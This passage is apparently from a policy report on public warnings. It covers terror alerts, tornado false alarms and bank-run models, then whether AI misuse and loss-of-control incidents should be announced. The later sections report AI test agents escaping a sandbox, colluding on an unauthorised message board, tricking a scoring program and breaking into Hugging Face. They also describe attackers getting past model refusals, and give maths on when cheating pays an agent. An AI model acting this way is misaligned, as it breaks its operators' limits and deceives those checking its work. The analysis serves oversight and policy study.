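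The study estimates that people's response to the alerts prevented between 1,269 and 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 35% to 45% of the number that occurred. A more natural comparison is with the number that would have occurred with no response, which gives a reduction of about 26% to 31%. A further 8% to 15% of the observed casualties might have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did in the spring.

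These figures are less certain than the measurements of movement. They are based on an association early in the war between how much people moved after alerts and how many were then hurt, and places where people moved more may have differed in other ways. The higher estimate also assumes nobody would have sheltered at the right moment without an alert, while the lower one allows that some would have.

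Before dates such as Victory Day and Independence Day, the Ukrainian government issued nationwide warnings based on intelligence about Russian plans. On those days, people responded about 50% more strongly to local air-raid alerts than to similar alerts in the same period. (The paper's introduction gives the response as nearly twice the usual size.) People may have been more watchful on those dates even without the warnings, but the finding suggests that a general warning can be useful if a specific one follows, because it makes people more ready to act on the siren.

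Evacuation texts show a similar decline. A study summarised in The Living Library's *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response to SMS* found that phone connectivity dropped by 80% within 90 minutes of the first alerts, and that later messages had less effect. Part of that decline occurred because people had already left, rather than because of fatigue.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

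About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Researchers disagree about whether this has led Americans to stop paying attention to the warnings.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes in different parts of the country from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. They also found that false alarms and the length of advance warning affected casualties about equally, so forecasters could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes.

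Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from four surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern states. The share of false alarms in a respondent's county did not predict whether that person reported acting after a warning. People guessed that 39% of local warnings were false, but the average for their counties was close to 88%. Those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to have acted. When a warning turned out to be false, people mostly remembered feeling relieved and grateful, and no angrier than during the warning itself. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are unsure whether to issue a warning to issue it.

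Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, help to explain the conflict. They interviewed people within a month of severe weather. As in the later surveys, people's estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. But people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have acted. An increase of ten percentage points in a county's false alarm rate was associated with 18% lower odds of taking any protective action. For the same increase, the estimates from the south-eastern surveys were 3% to 6% higher odds, with margins of error that include zero.

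Several differences between the studies could produce this gap.

- **What they measured.** Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which nobody can misremember but which depend on much besides taking shelter. The surveys relied on what people said they had done, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that memory may have distorted the answers.
- **How much counties differed.** In the south-eastern surveys nearly every county had a high share of false alarms, and 30% of respondents lived where every warning in five years had been false. Counties averaged about 13 warnings each in that time, so the difference between 85% and 100% comes down to two tornadoes. A real effect would be hard to see in figures like these.
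- **What people call a false alarm.** Some of those whom Trainor and colleagues interviewed meant a mistake, some meant a test of the sirens, and a few said there was no such thing. Many thought a warning justified even if no tornado came.

It's odd that people react to a false-alarm rate they can't estimate. Perhaps they learn from experience without being able to put a number on it, as someone can know a bus is unreliable without knowing how often it is late. Or counties with many false alarms may differ from others in some way the studies missed.

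False alarms probably weaken the response to tornado warnings. The casualty figures and the prompt interviews both support this, and the south-eastern surveys were poorly suited to detecting an effect. In 1990 Mileti and Sorensen called the cry-wolf effect a myth, which now looks too confident. But the effect seems moderate, even though three in four warnings prove false. It may be larger for terrorism warnings, because people usually find out soon whether a tornado came, but if an attacker waits out an alert, they can't tell whether the threat was real.

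### Alarm without protection

An alert that prompts no protective action may still change how people live. In a laboratory experiment, Bausch, Faria and Zeitzoff (2013), *Warnings, Terrorist Threats and Resilience*, had participants choose between a safe option and lotteries that usually paid more but carried a small chance of a large loss, much as going to a concert is usually enjoyable and very rarely disastrous. The paper uses "resilience" to mean continuing to take the risks that are worth taking. Precise information about the danger made participants more willing to take risks. Warnings without information didn't change their overall willingness but did affect which risks they took.

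The first result makes sense if people overestimate rare dangers. Suppose a lottery pays 10 but has a 1% chance of losing 200, while the safe option pays 5. The lottery is worth 9.9 − 2 = 7.9 on average, more than the safe option. Someone who thinks the chance of loss is 5% values the lottery at 9.5 − 10 = −0.5 and plays safe. Telling her the true figure makes her more willing to take the risk, which leaves her better off on average. The second result suggests that a vague alert could lead people to switch activities without making them safer. However, the participants were risking money, and people may react differently to a risk of death.

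Outside the laboratory, some people do avoid crowds and public transport when they fear terrorism. *More Is Not Always Better* (Dev and Grabiszewski, 2019) cites a study by the economist David Kalist, which found that attendance at major league baseball games dipped as American alert levels first rose after September 2001. It also cites research on Israeli commuters, who switched from public transport to private vehicles as they came to see terrorism as a greater risk. In a Gallup poll of June 2017, 38% of Americans said that recent terrorism had made them less willing to attend events with thousands of people, and 46% said it had made them less willing to travel abroad. However, the poll asked about attacks, not alerts, and people who say they are less willing to go may still go. In Washington, midday Metro ridership barely fell on high-alert days.

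Staying away from a place protects people if the attack would have happened there. Otherwise, people miss an afternoon out and businesses lose customers. Staying away may also put people in danger if they drive a long way to avoid taking a train.

Extra guards may add to the public's fear or relieve it. Dev and Grabiszewski assume in their model that people feel safer when there is more security, so more of them come, which can raise the expected number of deaths. Suppose 400 people visit a market where an attack would succeed 60% of the time and a successful attack would kill one visitor in a hundred. An attack would then kill 2.4 people on average. If more guards cut the chance of success to 40% but the crowd doubles to 800, the average rises to 3.2, and the market becomes a more attractive target. The returning crowd more than cancels the benefit of security here, whereas in Keohane and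 Zeckhauser's model it only cancelled it.

If the guards frightened people instead, and only 300 came, an attack would kill 1.2 people on average. Fear would then save lives but reduce the market's trade. People's reaction probably depends on what they are used to. Armed officers are a familiar sight at an airport, but outside a primary school they might make parents wonder what had happened.

### Do warnings cause panic?

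Officials sometimes hold back a warning because they fear panic, as one American official said of the red alert in 2003. Disaster research gives this fear little support. Mileti and Sorensen report that field studies contradict the belief in public panic and hysteria. Lindell and Perry also say that panic rarely occurs, and that when people respond badly to a disaster, the cause is more often poor information than poor thinking. The usual problem is that people delay acting while they wait for someone to confirm what they have heard. In Ukraine, too, the problem after several months was that people moved too little.

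But sensible people can still do harm together. In the study of evacuation texts, many people outside the warned areas also left. Each may have made a reasonable choice, but together they could have blocked the roads for those in real danger. The economic panic that worried Zelensky can work the same way, because an investor who expects others to pull out has good reason to pull out first.

Economists often call this kind of rush a "panic." *Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025) shows how a promise to give a warning later can prevent a panic. Its main examples are bank runs and debt crises.

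In a version of their simplest example, two savers have money in a bank. There is a 10% chance that the bank is strong and will survive whatever they do, a 10% chance that it is doomed, and an 80% chance that it will fail only if someone withdraws. A saver who withdraws today gets 1. A saver who leaves her money in gets 2 if the bank survives and nothing if it fails. If she withdraws tomorrow from a failing bank, she gets 0.95, because the delay costs her a little.

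If each saver expects the other to withdraw today, leaving the money in pays off only if the bank is strong, so the expected payoff is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Both therefore withdraw, and a bank that could have survived fails. Announcing today that the bank isn't doomed may not prevent this, because each saver can still fear that the other will withdraw.

Now suppose the regulator promises to issue an alert tomorrow if, and only if, failure has become certain by then, whether because the bank was doomed or because someone has already withdrawn. A saver can wait and withdraw only if the alert comes. Even if the other saver withdraws today, waiting is worth

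0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.055,

which is more than the 1 she would get by withdrawing today. If the other saver also waits, it is worth more still. Both therefore wait, the in-between bank survives, no alert comes, and they leave their money where it is. Only a doomed bank fails.

The cost of waiting has to be small but above zero. In this example it must be below 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. If it were 0.15, waiting would be worth only 0.965 when the other saver withdraws, and the run could still happen. The cost must be above zero so that a saver who plans to withdraw whatever happens will do so today to avoid it. Anyone who waits must therefore intend to follow the alert.

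The nearest equivalent in a security scare is a rush in which people harm one another, such as drivers jamming the only road out of a city. An official could promise to tell a district by six o'clock if it has to leave, which would give residents a reason to stay at home until then. If they heard nothing by six, they could infer that they did not have to leave, which they could not infer from the silence of an agency that had made no such promise.

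The model suits slow dangers better than sudden ones. People told to expect a missile within minutes can't safely wait, and officials seldom know for certain that an attack is coming. The model also assumes that the regulator keeps its promise. A bank's weakness doesn't change in response to the timetable, but an attacker who read it might time a strike around it.

### What a useful alert contains

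Mileti and Sorensen say a warning should tell people what the hazard is, where and when it will strike, what to do, and who is giving the warning. For threats that last more than a few minutes, people also need to know when they can stop taking protective action.

| | British level "severe" | American tornado warning | Ukrainian air-raid alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | The whole country | A mapped area | One region |
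| Time | Within six months | Within minutes | Now |
| Action | Stay vigilant and report suspicions | Take shelter | Take shelter |
| Source | Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre | National Weather Service | Ukrainian government |
| End | No fixed date | Stated in the warning | A second message |

Telling people what to do seems to matter more than persuasive wording. In a survey experiment with 2,006 Ukrainians, described in FREE Policy Briefs' *Saving Lives During War*, people rated a message as much more effective when it included a clear evacuation plan, especially if they had no means of leaving on their own. Sophisticated framing made little difference. The experiment measured opinions of the messages, not whether people left. *Effects of COVID-19 Emergency Alert Text Messages on Practicing Preventive Behaviors*, a South Korean survey, offers similar evidence. People who read the alerts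 reported taking more precautions, partly because they believed the precautions worked, but more careful people may also be more likely to read alerts.

Warning a smaller area saves people time as well as worry. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year, valued at $2.7 billion, under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, when each warning covered whole counties. In a terrorism alert, though, naming a place can lead attackers to strike somewhere else.

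A warning can come too early. Black and Ashley (2011) cite research in which tornado warnings reduced deaths most when they came 10 to 15 minutes ahead, while much longer notice was associated with more deaths than no warning at all. One possible reason is that people who see no tornado after 15 minutes decide the danger was never real. If so, officials who issue early warnings should tell people how long the wait may be.

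Trainor and colleagues report that people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer. When several sources give conflicting messages, people look for more information, so agencies should agree on what to say before they speak. The American colour codes came from a source that many people distrusted, and they had no end date.

An end date limits the time people spend under alert, which seemed to be what tired Ukrainians. But a patient attacker also learns how long to wait, so the public's interest conflicts with the defender's. Setting a date to review the alert is a reasonable compromise.

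Officials often know only that an attack somewhere has become more likely, so they can't tell the public where or when to expect it, or what useful action to take. In such cases, privately warning the people who run stations and stadiums could provide most of the protection of a public alert while causing much less alarm.

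## Should serious AI misuse be announced publicly?

A company that finds criminals using its AI model can warn the likely victims privately, much as an official can warn station operators about a bomb threat. It can also close the attacker's account, and officials have no equivalent measure against a bomber. A public announcement is worth making only if it adds something to these measures.

A *misuse finding* is a company's evidence that people have used, or could use, an AI system to cause serious harm. An attacker learns different things from an announcement depending on whether it concerns a stopped campaign, a model that could do serious harm, or a general danger.

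### A campaign, a model and a general danger

In mid-September 2025 the American company Anthropic detected spies using its AI model Claude. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and had Claude do 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Over ten days it closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November. The spies had presumably known they had been detected since September, when their accounts stopped working, so the report gave new information mainly to other attackers.

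OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In August it had said only that it could not rule this out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing it at every stage. Both statements described what someone could do with the model, not an actual attack.

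The American government issued a much vaguer warning on 2 December 2026. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that three agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some encryption in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", yet one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), told operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to new encryption. An official declined to name the companies, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

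Only the Anthropic report gave other attackers evidence that a company had caught someone. The encryption warning gave them no information about their chance of being caught, and it may have encouraged some of them. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA believes adversaries are already collecting data to unlock later. An adversary who learns that encryption is about to improve has reason to collect more before it does. The warning is still worth issuing if enough operators upgrade, but the protection then comes from the new encryption rather than from deterrence.

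### An attacker with another model to use

An announcement deters an attacker if it convinces him that he is more likely to be detected than he thought and he has no good substitute for the model. In the running example, the attacker gains 10 from success and loses 10 from failure. Using the company's model is worth 4 to him if he expects its monitoring to stop him 30% of the time, but −1 if an announcement persuades him that the true figure is 55%.

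But suppose he can get a weaker model that nobody monitors. It halves his gain to 5 and leaves a 10% risk that something else stops him, in which case he loses 10. That option is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5, so he switches models and carries on.

| Model | Gain from success | Chance of being stopped | Worth to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored, before the announcement | 10 | 30% | 4 |
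| Monitored, after it | 10 | 55% | −1 |
| Weaker and unmonitored | 5 | 10% | 3.5 |
| Weaker, once its provider also monitors | 5 | 35% | −0.25 |

The adversary would already have switched to the weaker model once he estimated his risk on the monitored model at more than 32.5%. He would give up altogether only if the weaker model were nearly useless, with a gain below about 1.1, or if its provider also started monitoring.

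Publishing how often a company stops misuse may drive attackers to another model without reducing harm. Suppose a successful attack causes 20 units of harm with the company's monitored model and 10 with a weaker model, where 90% of attacks succeed. The company stops 55% of attackers, but they believe it stops 30%. If it keeps quiet, they use its model and the average harm per attempt is 0.45 × 20 = 9. If it publishes the true figure, they switch to the weaker model and the average harm is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The company also can no longer monitor these attackers, more than half of whom it would have caught.

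Real attackers do switch tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user later had it edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports also mentioned AI models, especially Chinese ones, running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI was relying on what the user wrote, but he had little reason to invent a success when writing to ChatGPT.

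In other cases too, a declaration about the newest model has little relevance to the attackers. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) describes an operator who had connected more than ten AI models to his tools. NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike* covers four hacking groups, active between May and August 2026, that the security company CrowdStrike studied. It reports that the groups mixed commercial models with *open-weight* ones, which anyone can download and run, and nearly always used older versions, partly to save money.

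A propagandist can easily switch models, because many of them write passable comments. Someone looking for unknown flaws in well-protected software may find that only a few models are good enough, so switching could cut his gain from 10 to 1 rather than from 10 to 5. Publicity about monitoring should therefore deter best when the monitored model is far better than any other the attacker can get, an advantage that lasts only until other models catch up.

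Light punishment also weakens deterrence. In the example, an attacker who is caught loses 10, but a banned spy may lose only an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes some criminals who didn't even lose their own accounts, because they were using access keys stolen from other companies. Like the would-be martyr, such attackers are hard to deter because they lose little if they fail.

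### Is a "Critical" declaration a credible signal?

The declaration about Astra came with sacrifices for OpenAI, which delayed parts of the model's development and release and limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI also warned customers that the safeguards might block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that this could include work unrelated to cybersecurity.

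These costs followed from a published rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a model that reaches the Critical level to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, regardless of release plans. This resembles the binding rules that Sawada and colleagues proposed for military signals. But OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached that level and whether its safeguards are sufficient, and the group that advises it on these decisions is made up of its own leaders.

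The costs show that OpenAI takes the danger seriously. They are weaker evidence that its safeguards stop attackers, just as money spent on an alert is weak evidence that a station is well guarded. An attacker would judge the safeguards by their test results. In tests that tried to get round its restrictions on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. This may not deter him. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so his tenth attempt may face tougher rules than his first.

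Thieves can also learn from the declaration which model is worth stealing, just as a hacker can infer from heavy protection on one company computer that the secrets are there. OpenAI could hardly have avoided this by staying silent, since it planned to sell the model and advertise what it could do.

### What a report gives away

Criminals can learn how to run a campaign from publicity about someone else's. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the method it had described in November 2025 had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic does not say that its earlier report caused the spread, and the timing doesn't prove that it did. Free software that does much of the same work was available to anyone, and skilled attackers could have reached the idea without help. The September report also includes snippets of malicious code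 and of instructions that attackers gave to the AI, according to a story carried by the radio station WDBO. Such samples help defenders recognise an attack, but a company could send them privately to the defenders who need them.

A report can also reveal what defenders are able to detect. The same report lists mistakes by which one criminal exposed his own equipment, and other criminals who read it will avoid them. This matters less if attackers would soon learn the same things anyway. One group linked to Russia had AI agents that checked whether security products recognised its software and rewrote the software if they did, so the group didn't need a public report to learn that it had been detected.

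Announcing misuse can also serve as marketing, because a company that calls its model dangerously capable is telling customers that it is capable. Anthropic closes its 2025 report by arguing that the abilities that helped the spies make Claude crucial for defence, and *Path to Astra* calls the model OpenAI's "most aligned" to date. These claims may be true. Anthropic also made unflattering admissions: the spies had got past Claude's training, and Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. But outsiders could check little of the report, because it contained none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders could have looked for in their own records. The 2026 report included some.

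### What happens when people publish software flaws

Researchers have studied a similar choice in software security for more than twenty years. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can publish it immediately, tell only the maker, or wait to publish it until there is a *patch*, an update that fixes the flaw.

Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, compared attacks on secret flaws, published flaws without a patch, and published flaws with one. The patched flaws attracted the most attacks on average. When the patch was also the first public news of a flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. When the flaw was already public, the patch reduced attacks. A patch thus reveals to attackers where the flaw was, and many computers remain vulnerable for a while because their owners haven't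 installed it.

Publicity also makes software companies release patches faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) found that, compared with limited disclosure, full publication made attacks start sooner and spread to more targets, but did not change their total volume.

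Keeping a threat secret also harms people, though these victims are harder to count. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş examined software flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew of them. A few attackers exploited these flaws for 312 days on average before disclosure. Many more then exploited them for a shorter time, and the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

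These studies support the fear that publicity teaches a method to new attackers, but they also show that the harm depends on whether a fix is ready. Suppose ten attackers know a method that works half the time, so five succeed. If publication lets defenders cut the success rate to 20%, the number of attackers can grow to 25 before more than five succeed. But if defenders need a month to put the fix in place and new attackers need a day to start using the method, publication does harm for most of that month.

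Attackers now need less time to turn a new patch into a working attack. Google's security researchers found at least one case in which an AI system did this within hours, with no human involved, according to an Odia-language news report by ETV Bharat (2026). Suppose owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable computers each week. An attacker who needs ten days finds 37% of the computers still vulnerable, while one who needs six hours finds 98%. Publicity also attracts fakes. After the release of two patches in October 2026, hundreds of fake, AI-generated examples of attacks appeared online, and experts had to check them.

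A company that runs its own AI model can fix a weakness for every user at once, without waiting for thousands of owners to install an update, so it can often publish the method of misuse soon afterwards. But nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a published method may keep working on them indefinitely.

### Who can use the news

Victims have the best claim to hear about an attack, but they don't always need a public announcement. Anthropic could notify organisations hit by GTG-1002 directly. Fraud is different because a company can't contact everyone a scammer might approach. OpenAI found a network that used ChatGPT to pose as law firms and offer to recover money lost in earlier scams. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms issued public alerts about it. Someone who has read such an alert can refuse to pay the "service fee",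 whereas a national threat level doesn't give people such a clear and useful way to protect themselves.

Other AI companies can use a report to look for the same people on their own systems. This is also the most likely way for publicity to deter an attacker, because it makes switching to another company's model less useful. In the table above, the weaker model becomes worthless to the attacker when its provider's chance of stopping him rises from 10% to 35%, an increase that neither provider could achieve alone.

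Publicity also allows outsiders to check claims. The firms behind the December encryption warning told the government privately, so experts had to interpret the tone of the official statements. Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on encryption, told reporters that such a statement was "not business as usual", while an executive at an encryption company said it wasn't a dire warning. Both could be right, but without the findings, outsiders couldn't judge how urgent the upgrade was. Still, publishing details of a weakness in encryption might help attackers for years, because replacing encryption takes far longer than closing an account.

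### Telling some people first

Staged disclosure avoids part of this conflict by telling people in the order they can act. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that Google learned of criminals' plans for a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw, which it believed they had exploited with the help of AI. Google worked with the software's maker on a patch and disrupted the plan before publishing the case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). OpenAI went public at an earlier stage with two unknown flaws that Astra had found during testing. It announced that they existed, without describing them, while it was still reporting them to the affected software's maintainers.

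| Who hears | What they can do | What other attackers learn | Who can check the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the company | The company closes accounts | Nothing, unless the banned user talks | Nobody |
| Victims and police | Remove the intruder, investigate | Little | Victims, from their own records |
| Other AI companies | Look for the same users | Little | Those companies |
| The public, after the others | Recognise a fraud, improve defences | That the company catches people, and perhaps how | Anyone, if the report includes evidence |

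Private sharing between companies can greatly reduce the value of an attack to someone who switches companies after being banned. Suppose three AI companies each have a 55% chance of catching him, and a ban does him no harm as long as another company will take him. If the companies don't share what they find, all three must catch him separately to stop him, which happens 17% of the time, and the attack is worth about 6.7 to him. If the first company to catch him tells the other two and they can recognise him, his chance of being stopped rises to 55% and the attack is worth −1 to him.

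This cooperation deters an attacker only if he knows about it. The companies could therefore announce that they share findings about banned users but keep the details private, as the official at the ten stations published the number of guards but hid their positions. An attacker would also want evidence that the companies do share findings. They could provide it by occasionally reporting campaigns that several of them stopped together, without explaining how they recognised the people involved.

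A case from October 2026 illustrates the practice and its limits. The security firm Straiker said criminals had used several AI models, including Claude and xAI's Grok, to target more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. According to Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks*, Anthropic revoked the attackers' login, and xAI began an investigation after it was told. When a model refused a request, however, the attackers reportedly switched to existing attack code, which no agreement between AI companies can take away from them. Straiker's account lacks independent confirmation, and its figure of 400 counts targets rather than successful break-ins.

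Telling governments brings in people who can make arrests and warn whole industries, but it can be slow. The FBI warned on 13 November 2026 about a free security-testing tool that criminals had been misusing since at least August. Governments may also have reasons to keep a flaw secret, since their own spies can use it. A company that shares a finding only with a government has to trust it to pass the warning on. Setting a date for publication in advance would reduce that risk, provided the date could move if no repair was ready. (Whether the law should require such reports is clearest for incidents that AI agents cause themselves.)

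### Has anyone measured a deterrent effect?

No published study appears to have measured whether reports of AI misuse deter attackers. The companies that publish these reports count the misuse they caught. For example, in an analysis of 832 accounts it banned for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic describes how the users behaved but does not estimate how many others were deterred.

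Published cases do not settle whether announcing AI misuse deters it. Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in the cases it published in September 2026. Fear of detection could explain this, but so could safeguards, price or limited access, and the company can report only what it notices. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier disruption and wrote instructions apparently intended for other companies' models. This is evidence against deterrence, but it comes from only one determined group. Reports continue to describe new operations, including the Russian and Iranian ones in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, but there might have been more without publicity.

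Deterrence should be easier to test for AI misuse than for terrorism, because misuse is more common. Anthropic's 832 bans amount to about 16 a week. If a public report cut misuse by a fifth, bans would fall from about 416 in the six months before it to 333 in the six months after, a drop about three times the size of a typical chance difference. But companies also improve their detectors as they publish. Anthropic used its analysis of the banned accounts to update its detectors, so bans could rise while attempts fell.

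Researchers would therefore need to run the same unchanged detector on records from before and after each report. They would also need records from several companies, since a fall at one and a rise at another would mean that attackers had moved. For stronger evidence, a company could run a randomised trial like those of banners on decoy computers. It could show some randomly chosen suspicious users a notice that it reports crimes to the police and shares bans with other providers, then compare their later behaviour with that of the other suspicious users. These methods would not cover open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because nobody records that use.

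## Whom can an announcement about loss of control of an AI system influence?

A *loss-of-control finding* is evidence that an AI system has acted, or could act, outside the limits its operators set. Reading that a company catches people who misuse its AI models may deter a criminal, but if a system exceeds its limits with no criminal behind it, there may be no adversary to deter. Announcing the finding can still influence people, from the developer's own engineers to the owners of computers that the system might reach. It is much less clear whether the announcement can influence an AI system.

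### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Without being told to, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the company Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model it had never intended to release, and described the break-in as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

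At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, carried out an investigation, which is summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators found that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorised message board and worked for days on tricking the test's scoring program into accepting cheats.

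OpenAI's report gives the order of events.

| Date in 2026 | What people learned | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | No immediate action recorded |
| 27 June | Security staff traced an alert to the agents in the test | Let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal service | Took it offline, privately told the software's maker about the flaw, and resumed testing on 7 July |
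| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown attacker | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was safe |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence and realised they were investigating the same incident | Stopped the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | Stopped all work with the research model on 25 July |

OpenAI's announcement did little to stop the agents, because the company's own monitoring had raised the alarm on 19 July and it had stopped the test a day before going public. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July reached OpenAI, but neither company knew then that OpenAI was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its role through a private conversation rather than the announcement, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that Hugging Face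 had already done so.

### Who changed what they did?

The developer's staff were best placed to prevent the break-in, and they needed an internal report rather than a public one. One team had noticed the message board in May, but in early July the leaders of incident response still didn't understand its significance.

At a conference in November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had moved a quarter of its product engineers to security work, as Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports. It had also paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks. These changes followed the announcement, but the incident alone would have been reason enough for them. The pause also had another cause. Altman told a journalist, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they pursued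 aims their developers did not intend. Publicity may at least have made it harder for OpenAI to abandon the changes quietly.

Other AI companies could not see OpenAI's internal records, so they had to rely on what it published. According to the news site Mission Local, the public learned after OpenAI's announcement that AI systems at Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The announcement may have prompted the two companies to check their own records or publish what they had already found. If so, this is its clearest effect, and it matters because the two companies' disclosures showed that the problem was not confined to OpenAI.

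OpenAI reached the people who ran exposed systems mainly through private notices. It told the maker of the vulnerable software about the flaws so it could fix them, and said it was directly notifying the owners of other services its agents had used. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened. A security manager elsewhere could respond to that news by looking for exposed passwords, which is useful against any intruder. The trade press reported the lessons, but nobody seems to have counted how many managers acted on them.

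Other victims and the public waited longer for news. In early September, Reuters reported that agents had hijacked a German website in May, according to Mission Local. OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The company explained that it had treated the hijacking as misalignment, like other cases it had already described, but had handled the Hugging Face case under its usual procedure for security incidents. That distinction makes sense to a researcher, but the owner of a hijacked website needs to hear at once, whichever team is handling the case. So do government departments. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* lists Australian government websites among the other alleged targets.

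Publicity about the Hugging Face break-in alerted governments to an incident they might not otherwise have heard of. California already had an incident-reporting law, but according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state judged that the break-in fell below the law's threshold. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further safeguards, and on 16 November the state sued OpenAI. The break-in itself explains most of this response, but both steps depended on someone disclosing it.

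Like a national threat level, the announcement gave the public very little to act on. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently linked to such tests, so most users had nothing to fix. The announcement could still inform voters.

People who might copy the agents are a familiar kind of adversary. OpenAI expects attackers to build groups of agents like these and use them deliberately. As with misuse reports, publishing the method is safer after the flaws it relied on are fixed.

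### Could a warning deter an AI system?

A public warning can deter an AI system only if the system knows about the warning, chooses actions by their expected consequences, and faces a real chance that people will detect a violation and act on it.

The information is the easiest part to supply. A model can learn of an announcement made after its training only if it finds the news through a search tool or somebody puts it in the instructions. The instructions can also include a warning that was never announced. In the RedHerring experiment, telling an AI agent about decoys reduced the number of real flaws it confirmed, even when the code contained no decoys. A direct notice can evidently change what a system does, but there seems to be no published test of whether a *public* warning deters an AI system.

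An agent that maximises its expected test score illustrates the second condition. Suppose a pass scores 1 point and honest work passes 10% of the time. Cheating passes 90% of the time if undetected, and the probability of detection is *d*. If detection only cancels the score, cheating has an expected score of 0.9 × (1 − *d*), which is higher than that of honest work unless *d* exceeds 89%. If detection also subtracts 1 point, the expected score from cheating is 0.9 − 1.9*d*, and honest work is better once *d* exceeds 42%.

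| Task | Detection needed if it only cancels the score | Detection needed if it also costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work passes 10% of the time | 89% | 42% |
| Honest work never passes | 100% | 47% |

An agent with an impossible task resembles the would-be martyr, because it loses nothing by failing. In May, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent such a task, which depended on files the agent could not reach, and the agent tried to get onto the internet.

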